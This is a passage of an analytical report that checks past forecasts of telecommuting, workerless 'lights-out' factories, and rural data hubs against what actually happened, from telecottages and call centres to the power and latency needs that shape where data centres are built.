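Early forecasters could, in principle, extend the past trend in telecommuting along a growth curve, compare people who telecommuted with people who didn't, study what led individuals to choose it, or build it into planners' traffic models. The available data allowed only the first method, which doesn't explain why anyone would start or stop telecommuting.

Many forecasts of telecommuting estimated its maximum possible effect. Tal's *Overestimation Reduction in Forecasting Telecommuting as a TDM Policy* collects 13 estimates of how far telecommuting would cut car travel, a common goal of travel demand management (TDM). The earliest, from 1969, multiplied the number of work trips in each occupation by a guess at the share that telecommunications could replace. It had one version for "extreme optimism" and another half as high. Later forecasts borrowed those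 guesses. A 1978 report described its upper limit as "not so much forecast as a statement of potential", but the forecasts that adopted its method often left out that warning.

From the late 1980s, forecasters split the problem into steps. Mokhtarian estimated how many people can telecommute, how many of them want to, how many will, and how often, then multiplied the estimates. The four links divide a scenario about robots in much the same way, and in both cases every extra step makes the result smaller. Tal found that the predicted cuts in travel shrank steadily between 1977 and 2002. He compared the forecasts with each other and not with actual travel, so this doesn't prove that the later ones were more accurate. The later forecasters also had less time left before 2000, the year most of them were predicting, and could see that adoption was slow.

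Tal's explanation of the early bias is more troubling. Estimating what a technology could do takes little data, but estimating what will get in the way takes years of surveys and trials, so at first only the optimists can support their arguments with numbers. Fang and colleagues' thresholds for robots are at this early stage. They quantify what the machines must be able to do, but not how many firms will want them or where those firms will put them.

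### Capability came early and adoption came late

In 1993 the Department of Transportation estimated that 57.6 million people, or 45 per cent of the labour force, could telecommute. In spring 2020, during the pandemic, three surveys found 40, 50 and 62 per cent working at home. The questions differed and the economy had changed, but 45 per cent was a good estimate of how many could work at home.

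Only 1.6 per cent of the labour force was telecommuting at the time. The department listed seven conditions that a person had to meet before working from home:

- a job suited to it
- the ability to work without supervision
- an employer who supports it
- a manager who accepts it
- confidence that it won't harm their career or social life
- a quiet room
- adequate technology

If each condition held for 70 per cent of people, independently of the others, only about 8 per cent would meet all seven. Only the last condition is mainly about technology, and the department thought telecommunications were already good enough for most purposes.

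Nilles came to the same view. In the article that Government Executive carried, he told the news site CityLab that organisational and management culture mattered far more than technology, both in 1974 and forty years later. In 1982 Charles McClintock, a Cornell psychologist, said managers worried about how to judge people who weren't there, because many supervisors judged people by whether they turned up on time and properly dressed. Control Data, a computer company that promoted telecommuting, had around 80 of its 48,000 employees in its home-working scheme.

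Nilles reported productivity gains of at least 20 per cent in the company trials he reviewed. But he noted that every participant had volunteered, that the longest trial lasted about eight months, and that people may work harder because someone is studying them. A manager could reasonably doubt that the gains would hold for the whole staff. The trials that stalled did so because the managers who had championed them had left.

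Some of the resistance came from workers. In 1978 Continental Bank in Chicago sent two typists home with computers. One liked it, but the other became lonely and was glad to return to the office. Hummel cites a 1988 report by Tom Forester, who had worked at home for seven years. Forester described a "honeymoon period" of two to three years, followed by trouble with isolation, stress and family life.

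Poor equipment may help explain why telecommuting grew slowly in the 1980s. A telephone line then carried 300 bits a second, so a page of text took about 17 seconds to send, and home workers who processed insurance claims in South Carolina saved their work on cassette tapes. *Commodore Advert* suggests that slow networks may have held telecommuting back more than nervous managers did. If so, the numbers should have jumped when networks improved, but growth stalled between 1997 and 2001, as home internet connections were spreading. The share of Americans working mainly at home rose only from 3.2 per cent in 2000 to 4.5 per cent by the mid-2010s. Video calls were still poor for part of this time, so equipment may explain some of the later delay, but not most of it.

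### What the pandemic changed

In April 2020, people mostly used the laptops and software they already had in February. But governments and employers had sent them home, nearly all at once, and nobody had to ask a manager for permission to work there.

During the pandemic, whole teams worked from home at once, and this made a difference. An employee who stays home alone misses conversations in the office and may look less committed. When the whole team is at home, nobody has that disadvantage, and colleagues have to learn to work by video and shared documents. Firms thinking of moving to a cheaper town face the same coordination problem. The pandemic was also the large trial that firms had never run. It did not rely on volunteers, and it lasted long enough for people to get past the first few weeks.

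In 2021 the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis predicted that 20 per cent of full working days would be worked at home after the pandemic, compared with 5 per cent before it. They thought part of the change would last because working at home had gone better than people expected, firms and employees had paid for equipment and learned how to use it, and the stigma had mostly gone. Many people were also still wary of crowds, and inventors were improving the tools. In mid-2023 the economists measured 28 per cent, so their forecast was too low, unlike the forecasts of earlier decades, which had been too high.

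The share of people who mainly work at home fell from 17.9 to 13.8 per cent between 2021 and 2023, which is consistent with many people having settled into splitting the week between home and the workplace. Amazon and the US federal government have since ordered most staff back full time, so the 28 per cent figure may be out of date.

### Relocation stopped at the suburbs

Forecasters also predicted where people would live. In 1991 the journalist Roger Karraker wrote that data links could bring telecommuting to rural areas and end two centuries of "brain drain" from the countryside to the cities. Elon University keeps his article in a database of early predictions about the internet.

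The evidence at the time suggested a smaller effect on where people lived. The Department of Transportation describes a two-year trial that compared telecommuting California state employees with a control group who kept going to the office. About 6 per cent of the telecommuters had moved, or were thinking of moving, at least 45 miles farther from work, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people actually moved. Mokhtarian reported that telecommuters in early trials lived about twice as far from work as their colleagues, but that could be because people with long commutes were the keenest to telecommute.

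The pandemic made a much larger test possible. In 2021 Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom used change-of-address records from the US Postal Service and housing data from the property website Zillow to see where people and businesses had moved. In large American cities, both had moved from the dense centre to the suburbs, which they named the "donut effect". They found much less movement from large cities to smaller cities or towns.

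Their explanation is that most remote workers still go to the office on some days. Someone who commutes 30 minutes each way, five days a week, travels for five hours. With three office days, the same five hours allow 50 minutes each way, and with two they allow 75. That is enough to reach an outer suburb or a nearby town but not a village in another state. The same limit applies to a factory that still needs some staff, because a job that requires a person on site on some days has to be within reach of that person's home.

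A later study of payroll records, by a team that included Barrero, Bloom and Davis, found that the average distance between American employees and their employers rose from 10 miles in 2019 to 27 miles in 2023. An average can rise this much when a minority move very far and most people hardly move. A careful forecaster in 1990 could have predicted that the many people who split their week between home and office would live in a wider ring around big cities, and that the few who never go in could live wherever they chose.

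It is least certain that remote workers benefit the towns they move to. They bring salaries earned elsewhere, which an unstaffed factory would not do, and spend part of the money in local shops, but they also need houses. In 1996 Mokhtarian noted press reports that well-paid remote workers had moved to resort towns such as Telluride, Colorado, and pushed up land prices until people who had grown up there could no longer afford a home. She also warned that better connections let city firms take business from small towns. In 1993 the Department of Transportation expected telecommuting to do only a little for rural development in the near term. Few people moved to rural places, so there is little reason to think the department was mistaken.

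### What the sceptics got right and what they missed

Several people saw the problem early. Steve Steinberg of *Wired* wrote in 1994 that most employees believed they had to be seen at work to win promotion, and that this would keep telecommuting from catching on. In 1995 the writer Clifford Stoll doubted that people working at home would replace offices, though he thought telecommuting might suit jobs that don't require meeting anyone, such as data entry or telephone sales. For 25 years both men's forecasts looked more accurate than Drucker's.

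Steinberg correctly identified the obstacle, the belief that good employees are visible employees, but treated it as permanent. This belief weakened quickly once most people were no longer in the office. Stoll was wrong about the jobs, since the people who work from home today are disproportionately graduates in professional and managerial work, the group Nilles had picked out in the 1980s.

Mokhtarian's 1996 forecast may be the best of the sceptical ones. She predicted continued growth in large metropolitan areas with several centres, growth in some smaller cities, and some movement to the countryside, and summed it up as "evolution, not revolution". This is a fair description of where people went after 2020. Handy and Mokhtarian (1996) wrote in *The Future of Telecommuting* that the growth of telecommuting depended on whether employers offered the option and whether workers took it. They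 were right about that too, although nobody in this debate predicted the pandemic that led employers to offer it to so many workers at once.

### Whether the optimists were only too soon

Hummel writes that Toffler's prediction "has finally come true", and *Commodore Advert* similarly defends the whole idea of telecommuting as right but 40 years late. This is partly right. The optimists understood what the technology would allow, and in 2021 the share of Americans working mainly at home did reach the 15 to 20 per cent that Nilles is supposed to have predicted for 1992.

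But the forecasters expected falling computer prices and rising fuel prices to bring the change, and neither did. Between 1980 and 2019 the share of people mainly working at home rose from 2.3 to 5.7 per cent. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached 15 per cent around 2060. If it had kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would not have got there until the next century. The share among office workers probably grew somewhat faster, since many of the home workers in 1980 were farmers. Even so, without the pandemic the change they forecast would probably not have happened yet.

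The delay also matters to anyone who spends money based on a forecast. Suppose a town borrows at 5 per cent interest to prepare for remote workers, expecting them to be worth $1 million to it in ten years. That million is worth about $614,000 today. If the workers arrive after forty years instead, it is worth about $142,000, and the town has to make loan payments for thirty years longer than it planned.

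## Scoring the forecasts of factories without workers

Office staff could work from home, but machinists can't take their lathes with them, so forecasters expected factories to run without workers instead. Engineers call this a lights-out or dark factory, meaning a plant that can run for a stated period with no workers on the floor. The length of that period matters because a plant that runs alone only overnight still needs staff who live nearby.

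### The automatic factory of the 1950s

In November 1946 *Fortune* magazine published "Machines Without Men", and within ten years the idea was commonplace. In "The Brain Builders", a 1950s *Time* article about computers, businessmen look forward to a "big robot" that will run the production line, correct bad work, and inspect, pack and ship the product. People took it for granted that the machines were coming and argued mostly about what would follow. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, according to "Automation", a hostile article from the 1960s, predicted "a decade or more of ruin and despair" from unemployment. In *Calling All Jobs* (1954), the National Association of Manufacturers, an American employers' group, promised better machines and more jobs by 1975.

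Forecasters had some reason to expect factories without workers. In the early 1920s the A. O. Smith company built a plant in Milwaukee that made a car frame every eight seconds. According to Assembly Magazine, 180 operators made up to 10,000 frames a day, while 2,000 people working by hand had made 3,000. Time magazine put the number of operators at 75, which may have been a single shift, because making 10,000 frames at that rate takes more than 22 hours. The plant ran until 1958.

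But it made one kind of object in enormous numbers, and most factories don't. In the American Society of Planning Officials' *Automation and Urban Planning* (1960), Mary McLean noted that the car industry's style of automation didn't suit the estimated 80 per cent of small American industry that worked in lots of 25 pieces or fewer. Robots were meant to help because firms could reprogram them for new jobs. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, started work at a General Motors (GM) plant in New Jersey in 1961, lifting red-hot door handles off a line. But The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) says industrial robots "utterly failed to gain traction" at the time.

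McLean also collected experts' predictions about plant location, some of which resemble Fang and colleagues' 2026 scenario. Frank Shallenberger, a Stanford professor, wrote in 1952 that plant location would "no longer be dependent upon availability of labor". The union leader George Meany saw no "compelling need" to put automatic plants near large population centres. McLean printed the same sentence under the name of the economist Walter Buckingham, so the two opinions may not be independent. Meany added that firms might move plants closer to their customers, which is the second phase of Fang and colleagues' scenario.

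Of the people McLean cited, only the geographer David Osborn had examined actual cases. He compared 12 plants before and after automation and reported in 1953 that it had had only a "slight effect on location". He expected a larger effect later, but his own measurements give a reason to doubt that. Employees per unit of output fell by an average of 63 per cent, but space per unit also fell, by 59 per cent. In another case McLean described, a plant making bodies for rifle grenades went from 23 operators to two, and from 10,800 square feet of machinery to 600, with the same output. A plant that shrinks like this has less reason to stay in the city for its workers, but also less reason to leave for cheap land. Osborn also noticed that automated plants had to be near somebody who could service their instruments.

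American factories did spread out in the decades that followed, to the suburbs and to the South. Buckingham attributed this partly to automation, which may have contributed. But lorries, motorways and single-storey buildings explain much of the move to the suburbs, and lower wages and weaker unions drew firms to the South because those firms still needed workers.

### Four dates from a panel of experts

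Most of these forecasts had no deadline. An exception was a survey of production engineers, whose results M. Eugene Merchant of the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron presented in 1975. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's combined answers, and then revise their own. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reproduces three of the survey's main predictions, and Modern Machine Shop's *MMS Looks Back* gives a 1978 version with a fourth.

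| Due | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Software that automates and optimises every step of making a part, in wide use | Missed |
| 1985 | Full automation of complete plants under a central computer "a reality" | A few plants came close, on some shifts |
| 1990 | More than half of new machine tools built into automatic systems | Missed |
| 2000 | The computer-run automatic factory a "full-blown reality" | True of a few plants, false of most |

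The first three dates are medians, so half the panel expected each event to happen later. A well-calibrated panel would have been too early about half the time, but not by decades on nearly every forecast. Forty years after the 1978 article, *Modern Machine Shop* found many workshops with no robots. It still called Merchant "spot-on", on the grounds that computers had connected the different parts of manufacturing. That is a more modest claim than the one he made, and it is easy to substitute a claim like that once the outcome is known.

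### General Motors builds the factory of the future

Roger Smith became head of GM in 1981, when Japanese companies were winning American drivers with cheap, reliable small cars. He thought GM's problem was the cost of labour and that robots would solve it. The Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution* estimates the cost of his plan at $40 billion to $45 billion. According to Weber (2008), in *GM Centennial*, GM aimed to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 by the end of the decade.

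The showpiece was Saginaw Vanguard, a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, that would make axles for front-wheel-drive cars. GM wanted it to become a lights-out factory. It had more than 50 robots, driverless carts, and automated parts storage. Its 42 hourly workers covered two shifts, and the third would run without workers.

Sources disagree on when the plant opened. Tracy (2016), in *Lights out manufacturing and its impact on society*, gives 1982, while Weber has it producing its first axles in the autumn of 1986. It was still far from finished in 1988. Kochan (1988), in *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts*, described a $52 million investment in which the machining area was running, the assembly area had barely reached testing, and GM hadn't yet built the automated kitting, which gathers the right set of parts for each axle. In trials the plant could switch from one axle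 design to another in under ten minutes, which was a real achievement. It began supplying axles for cars on sale in 1988. GM closed it in August 1992 without ever having run it lights-out, and moved some of its techniques to other plants.

Kochan's description shows that assembly was harder to automate than machining. A machine tool grips a block of metal in a known position and can keep cutting all night. An assembly robot has to find a part, pick it up the right way round and fit it to another part that may be slightly out of place. Steps like these were the last to work at Saginaw, and Fang and colleagues' dexterity score is about them.

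GM had similar trouble on a larger scale. Its new Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots, and the analyst Maryann Keller saw painting robots there spray each other and computers send body parts to the wrong cars. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991) retells her account and adds the plant manager's recollection that production improved when they took out the unproved technology. By November 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*, GM's two newest assembly plants employed more people and produced less per worker than many older factories of its American rivals. Smith admitted that "the software has been a problem." GM's best plant, a joint venture with Toyota in California, had relatively simple equipment.

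In 1986, GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7, according to the Tuck case study. These figures exaggerate the gap because GM made over two-thirds of its own parts, while Toyota bought more of its parts from suppliers, whose workers aren't counted. Still, it is clear enough that GM was less productive than Toyota. Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at all three big American carmakers, explained that GM had replaced hourly workers with technicians who cost more and machines so expensive that they had to run at full capacity to recover their cost.

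GM did choose a rural site in those years for its new Saturn brand's factory, a former horse ranch at Spring Hill, Tennessee, an hour's drive from Nashville. The company promised the most advanced car factory in the world and planned to employ about 6,000 people there. It put its plant with almost no workers in Saginaw, an established car-parts town.

Other companies tried to automate their factories in the 1980s, with similar results. IBM built a lights-out keyboard plant in Texas, but its fixed tooling couldn't handle variations in the product. Apple opened a highly automated Macintosh factory in Fremont, California, in 1984 and closed it in 1992. Jim Smith, an electronics consultant who had argued with Steve Jobs against the project, told Assembly Magazine that computer parts kept shrinking and the plant couldn't adjust. Jobs had boasted that labour would be just 2 per cent of a Mac's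 price. At that share, wages hardly affect where a company builds, and Apple chose one of the most expensive regions in the country.

### Counting the people in the plants that worked

Some plants did run unattended, and writers have cited them ever since. Their staff numbers vary wildly from one account to the next.

*Japan builds factory with no workers* (Hazelhurst, November 1981) described the Yamazaki machine-tool plant in Oguchi, near Nagoya. Six people worked each of two shifts, and the factory ran unstaffed for eight hours after midnight, so the headline was accurate for a third of the day. The company said a conventional plant would need 250 people a shift. These figures came from Yamazaki, which hoped to sell such factories for about $20 million each and had American and European delegations touring the plant when the reporter visited.

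The most famous case is Fanuc, the Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, whose robots build other robots. According to Tracy, the claim that they run unsupervised for up to 30 days comes from a 2003 CNN article. Assembly Magazine says 600 hours, which is 25 days, and adds that people are there for maintenance or in case something goes wrong. Some accounts say there are four workers per shift. That number may come from a reporter's description of one room, quoted in BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010), where "you might see four people" on a floor as big as a football field.

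FANUC itself claims only "long hours of continuous unmanned machining". It says that robots carry out every step of making its servo amplifiers, but that in another factory many robots assemble spindles alongside human workers. In 2024 it opened a new machining factory designed with its workers in mind. These accounts can all be true, since machining can run unattended for weeks and some assembly can run without workers, while other assembly can't.

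Philips makes electric shavers in the Dutch town of Drachten. Wikipedia's *Lights out (manufacturing)* lists 128 robots and nine people there, with the people checking quality at the end of the line. Those nine are only part of the staff. In 2012 the plant had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in Zhuhai, China. Tracy also describes a brewery in Mexico that runs with six people a shift, but the manager he quotes is talking about driverless vehicles that replaced forklifts, so the six may be only the warehouse staff.

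| Plant | Usual claim | Fuller count |
|---|---|---|
| A. O. Smith, Milwaukee | 75 men | 180 operators |
| Yamazaki, Oguchi | No workers | 12 over two shifts, none on the third |
| GM, Saginaw | None on the third shift | 42 hourly workers, plus salaried staff; third shift never ran alone |
| Fanuc, Oshino | 30 days alone | Machining alone for long periods, people in some assembly |
| Philips, Drachten | Nine workers | Several dozen a shift |
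| General Electric, Winchester, Virginia | No one on the light-bulb lines | Maintenance crews; about 200 jobs when it closed in 2010 |

The small staff numbers given for these factories usually include only operators, the people who handle the product, and leave out technicians, engineers and cleaners. A forecaster can fix this by asking how many people enter the building in a week, which for a desert site is also the number who need housing.

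Enno de Boer of the consulting firm McKinsey told Assembly Magazine that eliminating the last 30 per cent of human operators is "inherently expensive". Fang and colleagues expect most of the savings to come only after those operators are gone, so the most expensive stage of automation is also the one that would let a plant move.

### Tesla, Adidas and Arrival

In 2018, Tesla repeated GM's experience. Elon Musk had planned a highly automated line for the Model 3 at Fremont, but production fell far behind its target. Tesla removed a network of conveyors that didn't work, brought in more people and put up an extra assembly line in a tent beside the factory. Musk wrote that humans were "underrated."

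Adidas was testing a different idea, that robots would bring factories home from countries with low wages. Fanuc's American arm had made that argument since at least 2004, and one of its executives predicts in GE's *More Robots, More Jobs* that manufacturing will go wherever the best technology and processes are. Adidas opened two robot shoe factories, called Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta. Each employed about 160 people. Together they aimed to make about a million pairs a year, when the company was selling roughly 400 million. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia, where most of its shoes were already made and suppliers had the know-how.

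Ansbach was the home town of Oechsler, the company that ran the plant, and is not far from Adidas's headquarters. So although the town is small, the plant's location isn't clear evidence of work moving to the periphery.

In a book published in 2024, Lee and colleagues named the micro-factories of Arrival, a British maker of electric vans, as a sign of the night-time economy to come. Instead of using a long assembly line, Arrival planned to have small groups of robots build vans in ordinary warehouses close to the cities that would buy them. It planned plants in Bicester, near Oxford, and in the Carolinas. The company ran short of money before it could produce vans in any quantity, and its British businesses went into administration, a form of insolvency, in February 2024. The failure is little evidence about night work or location, because Arrival never got the machines to work at a cost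 that buyers and investors would accept. It does show that a company's announcement is weak evidence.

### China's dark factories

If the old forecasts are coming true, the first signs should appear in China, which installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. For *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report on dark factories for the state news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) first visited Shenyang Machine Tool in the north-east. At ten at night they saw almost nobody. Carts carried parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms loaded the machines. A manager said that one person used to mind one or two machines, and that efficiency had risen by 50 per cent.

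The company has turned three of its workshops, on an existing site in a city of several million people, into dark factories. They do machining, which Yamazaki ran at night in 1981. The second plant Wu and Hong visited processes iron ore and belongs to the mining arm of the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots patrol and clean the plant while staff control the process from a centre two kilometres away. The plant is near the mine, as ore plants were long before AI.

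Wu and Hong report more than 56,000 basic-level smart factories in China, over 9,000 advanced ones, more than 500 rated excellent and 15 at the top grade. These official grades measure how far a factory has digitised its work, and a plant can score well with a thousand people in it, so the totals are not a count of dark factories. "Dark factory" has no comparable official threshold, and a company can apply the term to a whole plant or to one workshop at night. Counting dark factories therefore requires choosing a definition first, such as nobody on the floor for 90 per cent of operating hours.

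Xiaomi opened a phone factory in 2024 in a new building in Changping, a district of Beijing. The company says the factory can run around the clock in the dark. It is the closest thing yet to the electronics plant that Fang and colleagues describe.

Unattended operation now covers machine tools, ore, phones and car welding lines, a wider range than in the 1980s, so capability has clearly grown. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, still finds the convincing results in long runs of similar products. A fixture that drifts slightly out of place can stop an unattended cell. Software that could predict such faults and act on them is mostly at the pilot stage, and many systems only display a warning, so someone has to be on duty to read it.

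Western firms are refitting their factories too. GM installed about 50 Fanuc robot arms at its Factory Zero in Detroit in 2026 while 1,300 workers were laid off, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers*. Factory Zero is the old Hamtramck plant, and its robots are much better than those of forty years ago, which once painted each other.

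### Whether any plant moved because it needed few workers

None of the plants in these accounts clearly did. Three come closest.

Fanuc's headquarters and several of its factories are in a forest in the village of Oshino, on the slopes of Mount Fuji. Fanuc moved its head office there from the Tokyo area in the 1980s and brought its engineers along, because it still needed them. Philips's plant is in Drachten, a rural part of the Netherlands where the company has had a factory since the 1950s, and robots helped to keep the factory there. General Electric's bulb plant was in a small city within reach of Washington and had a couple of hundred staff.

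The sample favors factories that are easy to reach, because those are the ones journalists visit, and it could miss an unstaffed plant somewhere obscure. It probably doesn't miss many, because a company with a working factory in a desert would have good reason to show it to customers and investors. The sample also includes few plants that could have moved. In most cases the technology fell short or wasn't adopted, so the owner never had the choice that the scenarios describe, and we can learn little from them about what an owner would do with a truly empty plant. The best evidence on that comes from the few companies that came close to running one, Yamazaki, Fanuc and Xiaomi, which built near their own engineers.

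| | 1950s | 1980s | Tesla, Adidas, Arrival | China, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Long runs of one product | Machining, little assembly | Fell short of the plans | Machining, ore, some phone assembly |
| Adoption | Large firms, mostly cars and chemicals | Showpieces, many closed by 1992 | Abandoned or cut back | Growing, with no agreed count |
| Relocation | Some spread, largely for other reasons | None to remote places | Toward customers, then reversed | Mainly refits, new plants near cities |
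| Local benefit | Not tested | Not tested | Jobs lasted a few years | No evidence of a remote town gaining |

Some automated mines, dams and gas wells have long been in remote areas. Automation has moved some of their workers but not the sites.

### Where the remaining people went

In 2010 the mining company Rio Tinto opened an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from its iron-ore mines in the Pilbara, a hot and thinly populated region of Western Australia. Controllers there oversee driverless trucks and trains. BHP runs parts of its copper mines in the Atacama from a centre in Santiago, roughly 1,000 kilometres to the south. The Atacama is one of Fang and colleagues' candidate sites, and some of its skilled mining jobs have moved to the capital while the machines have stayed beside the ore.

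Container ports have moved workers a shorter distance. At one of the newer terminals in Rotterdam, crane operators left their cabs high above the quay and now work from screens in an office at the port. The control room at the Ansteel plant is also close by. Companies can use remote control to put supervisors far away, but they don't have to.

Where the supervisors work may depend on how many people it takes to staff the plants. Suppose ten remote plants each need one supervisor on duty at all times, and each supervisor is busy for only a tenth of the shift. Filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so filling ten takes 42. A single centre watching all ten plants would have enough work, on average, for one supervisor. Two seats would leave some slack for when several plants need attention at once, and would take about nine people. The company saves 33 salaries,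 and the nine who remain want schools, an airport and other employers nearby. This is the shared pool of workers from Marshall's list, and it pulls the supervisors to a city while the machines go elsewhere.

The towns near the mines lose less from this than you would expect from the numbers, because many Pilbara miners already lived in Perth and flew in for their shifts. A new factory town that expected such jobs could lose more.

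Distance is a small obstacle to remote supervision. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message from Perth to the Pilbara and back takes about 15 milliseconds, plus any delay from cameras and network equipment. A person takes 200 milliseconds or more to react to something on a screen, so supervisors can be in another country. Robots from the Japanese company Telexistence restock drinks in convenience stores in Japan, working alone most of the time. When one drops a can or misjudges a shelf, a worker in Manila puts on a headset and takes control of its arms.

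In the desert, the line with 50 robot stations, which stopped about seven times a day, would be far easier to run if a remote operator in Manila could clear a jam in a minute, with no technician living nearby. Remote operators could therefore make relocation more likely. But they would also take away most of the jobs a town might have hoped to get from the factory, leaving the repairs that must be done on site.

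## Scoring the forecasts of rural data hubs

None of those factories clearly moved somewhere remote because it needed few workers, but they all had goods to ship. Information can be sent by cable, so forecasters have hoped since the 1980s that rural places could attract the work of handling it. They hoped first for village computer centres, then for call centres, and most recently for data centres, which are large buildings full of computers that store files, run websites and do the calculations behind AI. Companies did put data centres in the countryside, so these are the best evidence so far that an industry with few workers will move there.

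### Telecottages

In 1985 Henning Albrechtsen, a retired academic, opened Sweden's first telecottage in Vemdalen, a northern village near the Norwegian border. It let villagers share computers that few of them could have afforded. According to *Rural 'telecottages' in Sweden*, he wanted to bring jobs, training and services to the area.

The idea spread quickly. Visitors came to Vemdalen from all over Scandinavia, and an association of Nordic telecottages grew to about fifty members. Britain probably had more than a hundred telecottages at the peak, and it had its own Telecottage Association by the time of Bibby's *Teleworking* (1995). Australia's first opened in 1992 in Walcha, New South Wales. Caslon's *Cybercafe Note* quotes a 1991 report claiming that telecottages had "the potential to overcome many of the traditional handicaps" of remote communities. Like Toffler's forecast about the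 electronic cottage, that claim includes no date or number.

Rural data hubs were meant to bring work from city employers to villages. In *Employers offer staff a country life*, Watts cites research by the telephone company BT that put a firm's savings at £6,000 to £20,000 a year for each teleworker. BT stood to sell more lines if telework spread. In Kington, a small town near the Welsh border, a centre called KC3 ran a payroll service for the chemicals company ICI, and Tes reported that it had over 400 registered teleworkers. But that figure counts people who wanted work, whether or not employers had any for them.

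Telecottages in Britain and Ireland did little to match rural people with distant employers. Even if each of the fifty Nordic centres had supported ten jobs, they would have provided only 500 jobs in a region of more than 20 million people. How many centres lasted is hard to say, because a centre that stopped offering telework could stay open as a village computer room. Sharing equipment also made less sense once families could buy their own computers. The technology worked and the villagers were willing, but the forecast failed mainly because few employers took part.

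### Call centres

A call centre needs telephone lines, desks and people who can talk to customers, so in the 1990s many companies moved theirs away from expensive offices. The work did arrive in places such as Ljusdal, a Swedish municipality of 18,000 people, where nearly 40 companies did call-centre work in 2005 and employed more than 10 per cent of the working population (Nuur and Laestadius, 2007). Many of these firms had started locally rather than in response to government policy. In Lethbridge, a Canadian city of 77,000, Croil and MacLachlan found that the two largest private employers in 2005 were both call centres.

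Most of the call centre industry stayed in cities. Richardson and Marshall (1999) argued in *Teleservices, Call Centres and Urban and Regional Development* that technology let firms consider new locations, but that they still had to go where enough suitable workers lived. Firms in north-west England were willing to pay the higher costs of a large town rather than risk running short of staff in a small one. Richardson and Gillespie (2003) studied the Scottish Highlands in *The Call of the Wild* and concluded that call centres could make a valuable but limited contribution there.

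The jobs were also easy to lose. The government of the Canadian province of New Brunswick attracted call centres by promising low costs, but McFarland (2007) pointed out in *Vulnerable Jobs in the New Brunswick Call Centre Industry* that companies could do the same work anywhere in the world. During the 2000s companies moved much of it to India and the Philippines, and websites and automated phone menus took over many of the simplest calls. Because this kind of work can be done anywhere, a town that attracts it has little to keep it there. Unstaffed factories would be somewhat harder to move, but their owners could still build the next one in another town.

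### How a company chooses a site for a data centre

In the 2000s, companies began building very large data centres far from business districts. Google opened one in 2006 at The Dalles in Oregon, beside the Columbia River and its hydroelectric dams. In 2013 Facebook opened another in Luleå, in the far north of Sweden, where power is cheap and cold air does much of the cooling. Oregon and Iowa are still among the world's largest data centre locations, so this move has lasted.

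Data centers have two main kinds of operator. Hyperscale operators, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, build huge campuses for their own cloud and AI services, while colocation operators rent out space to other companies. *Where the Cloud Rests*, a study of American sites in 2018 and 2019, found that colocation operators preferred cities because their customers wanted their machines nearby. Hyperscale operators were more willing to build farther away for cheaper land and more power.

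Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, describe how operators narrow down the choice. A site has to pass four tests before anyone compares prices:

- **Power:** a large campus needs 100 to 500 megawatts around the clock, usually from a high-voltage line of at least 345 kilovolts.
- **Fibre:** the site needs access to the main optical cables.
- **Land:** local rules must allow heavy industrial use.
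- **Water:** a campus that uses water for cooling needs a large supply.

Costs and tax breaks matter only once a county has a suitable substation. A county without one may need years of planning and construction before it can compete.

The central finding of *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) is that the wait for power can matter more than its price. If a 100-megawatt campus contains $3 billion of chips that will be out of date in five years, every month they sit idle wastes about $50 million. Electricity that costs $20 less per megawatt-hour saves only about $1.5 million a month. A company with these costs would choose an expensive site that can connect this year over a cheap one that can connect in three years, and it may build its own gas plant rather than wait for the grid.

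### Why training can happen far away

AI companies use data centres for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which uses the finished model to answer people's requests.

During training, thousands of chips each work on a share of the data and combine their results after every small step, so they have to be close to each other. But nobody outside is waiting for a reply. The company sends the data in at the start and takes the model out at the end. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can deliver a two-terabyte model in under three minutes, which is negligible when a large training run can take months.

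Users wait for inference, so engineers have tended to put it near them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes inference centres as commonly urban, and therefore smaller, because cities have less spare power. But distance may matter less than this suggests. *XWind* (2026) explains that network delay mainly affects the wait for the first word of an answer, which already takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Large wind farms lie within a 20-millisecond round trip of Microsoft's existing data centres. Adding 20 milliseconds to a half-second wait lengthens it by 4 per cent.

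*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) lists driverless cars and conversational assistants among the services that need an answer within milliseconds, and summarising documents among the jobs that can wait. It treats a mixture as most likely, with urgent requests handled near users and heavier work in regional hubs. So inference will probably keep some computing in the cities, but is unlikely to pull all of it back there.

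### How rural the new sites are

Seets and Radde (2026) found, in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* for the Pew Research Center, that 13 per cent of the more than 3,000 American data centres operating in February 2026 were in rural areas, compared with 67 per cent of the more than 1,500 planned ones.

These figures count sites, not computing capacity. New centres are much larger than old ones, so the rural share of capacity could be well above 13 per cent. If rural centres were five times the size of urban ones, their share would be about 43 per cent. The planned group also includes land that companies have bought but not started building on.

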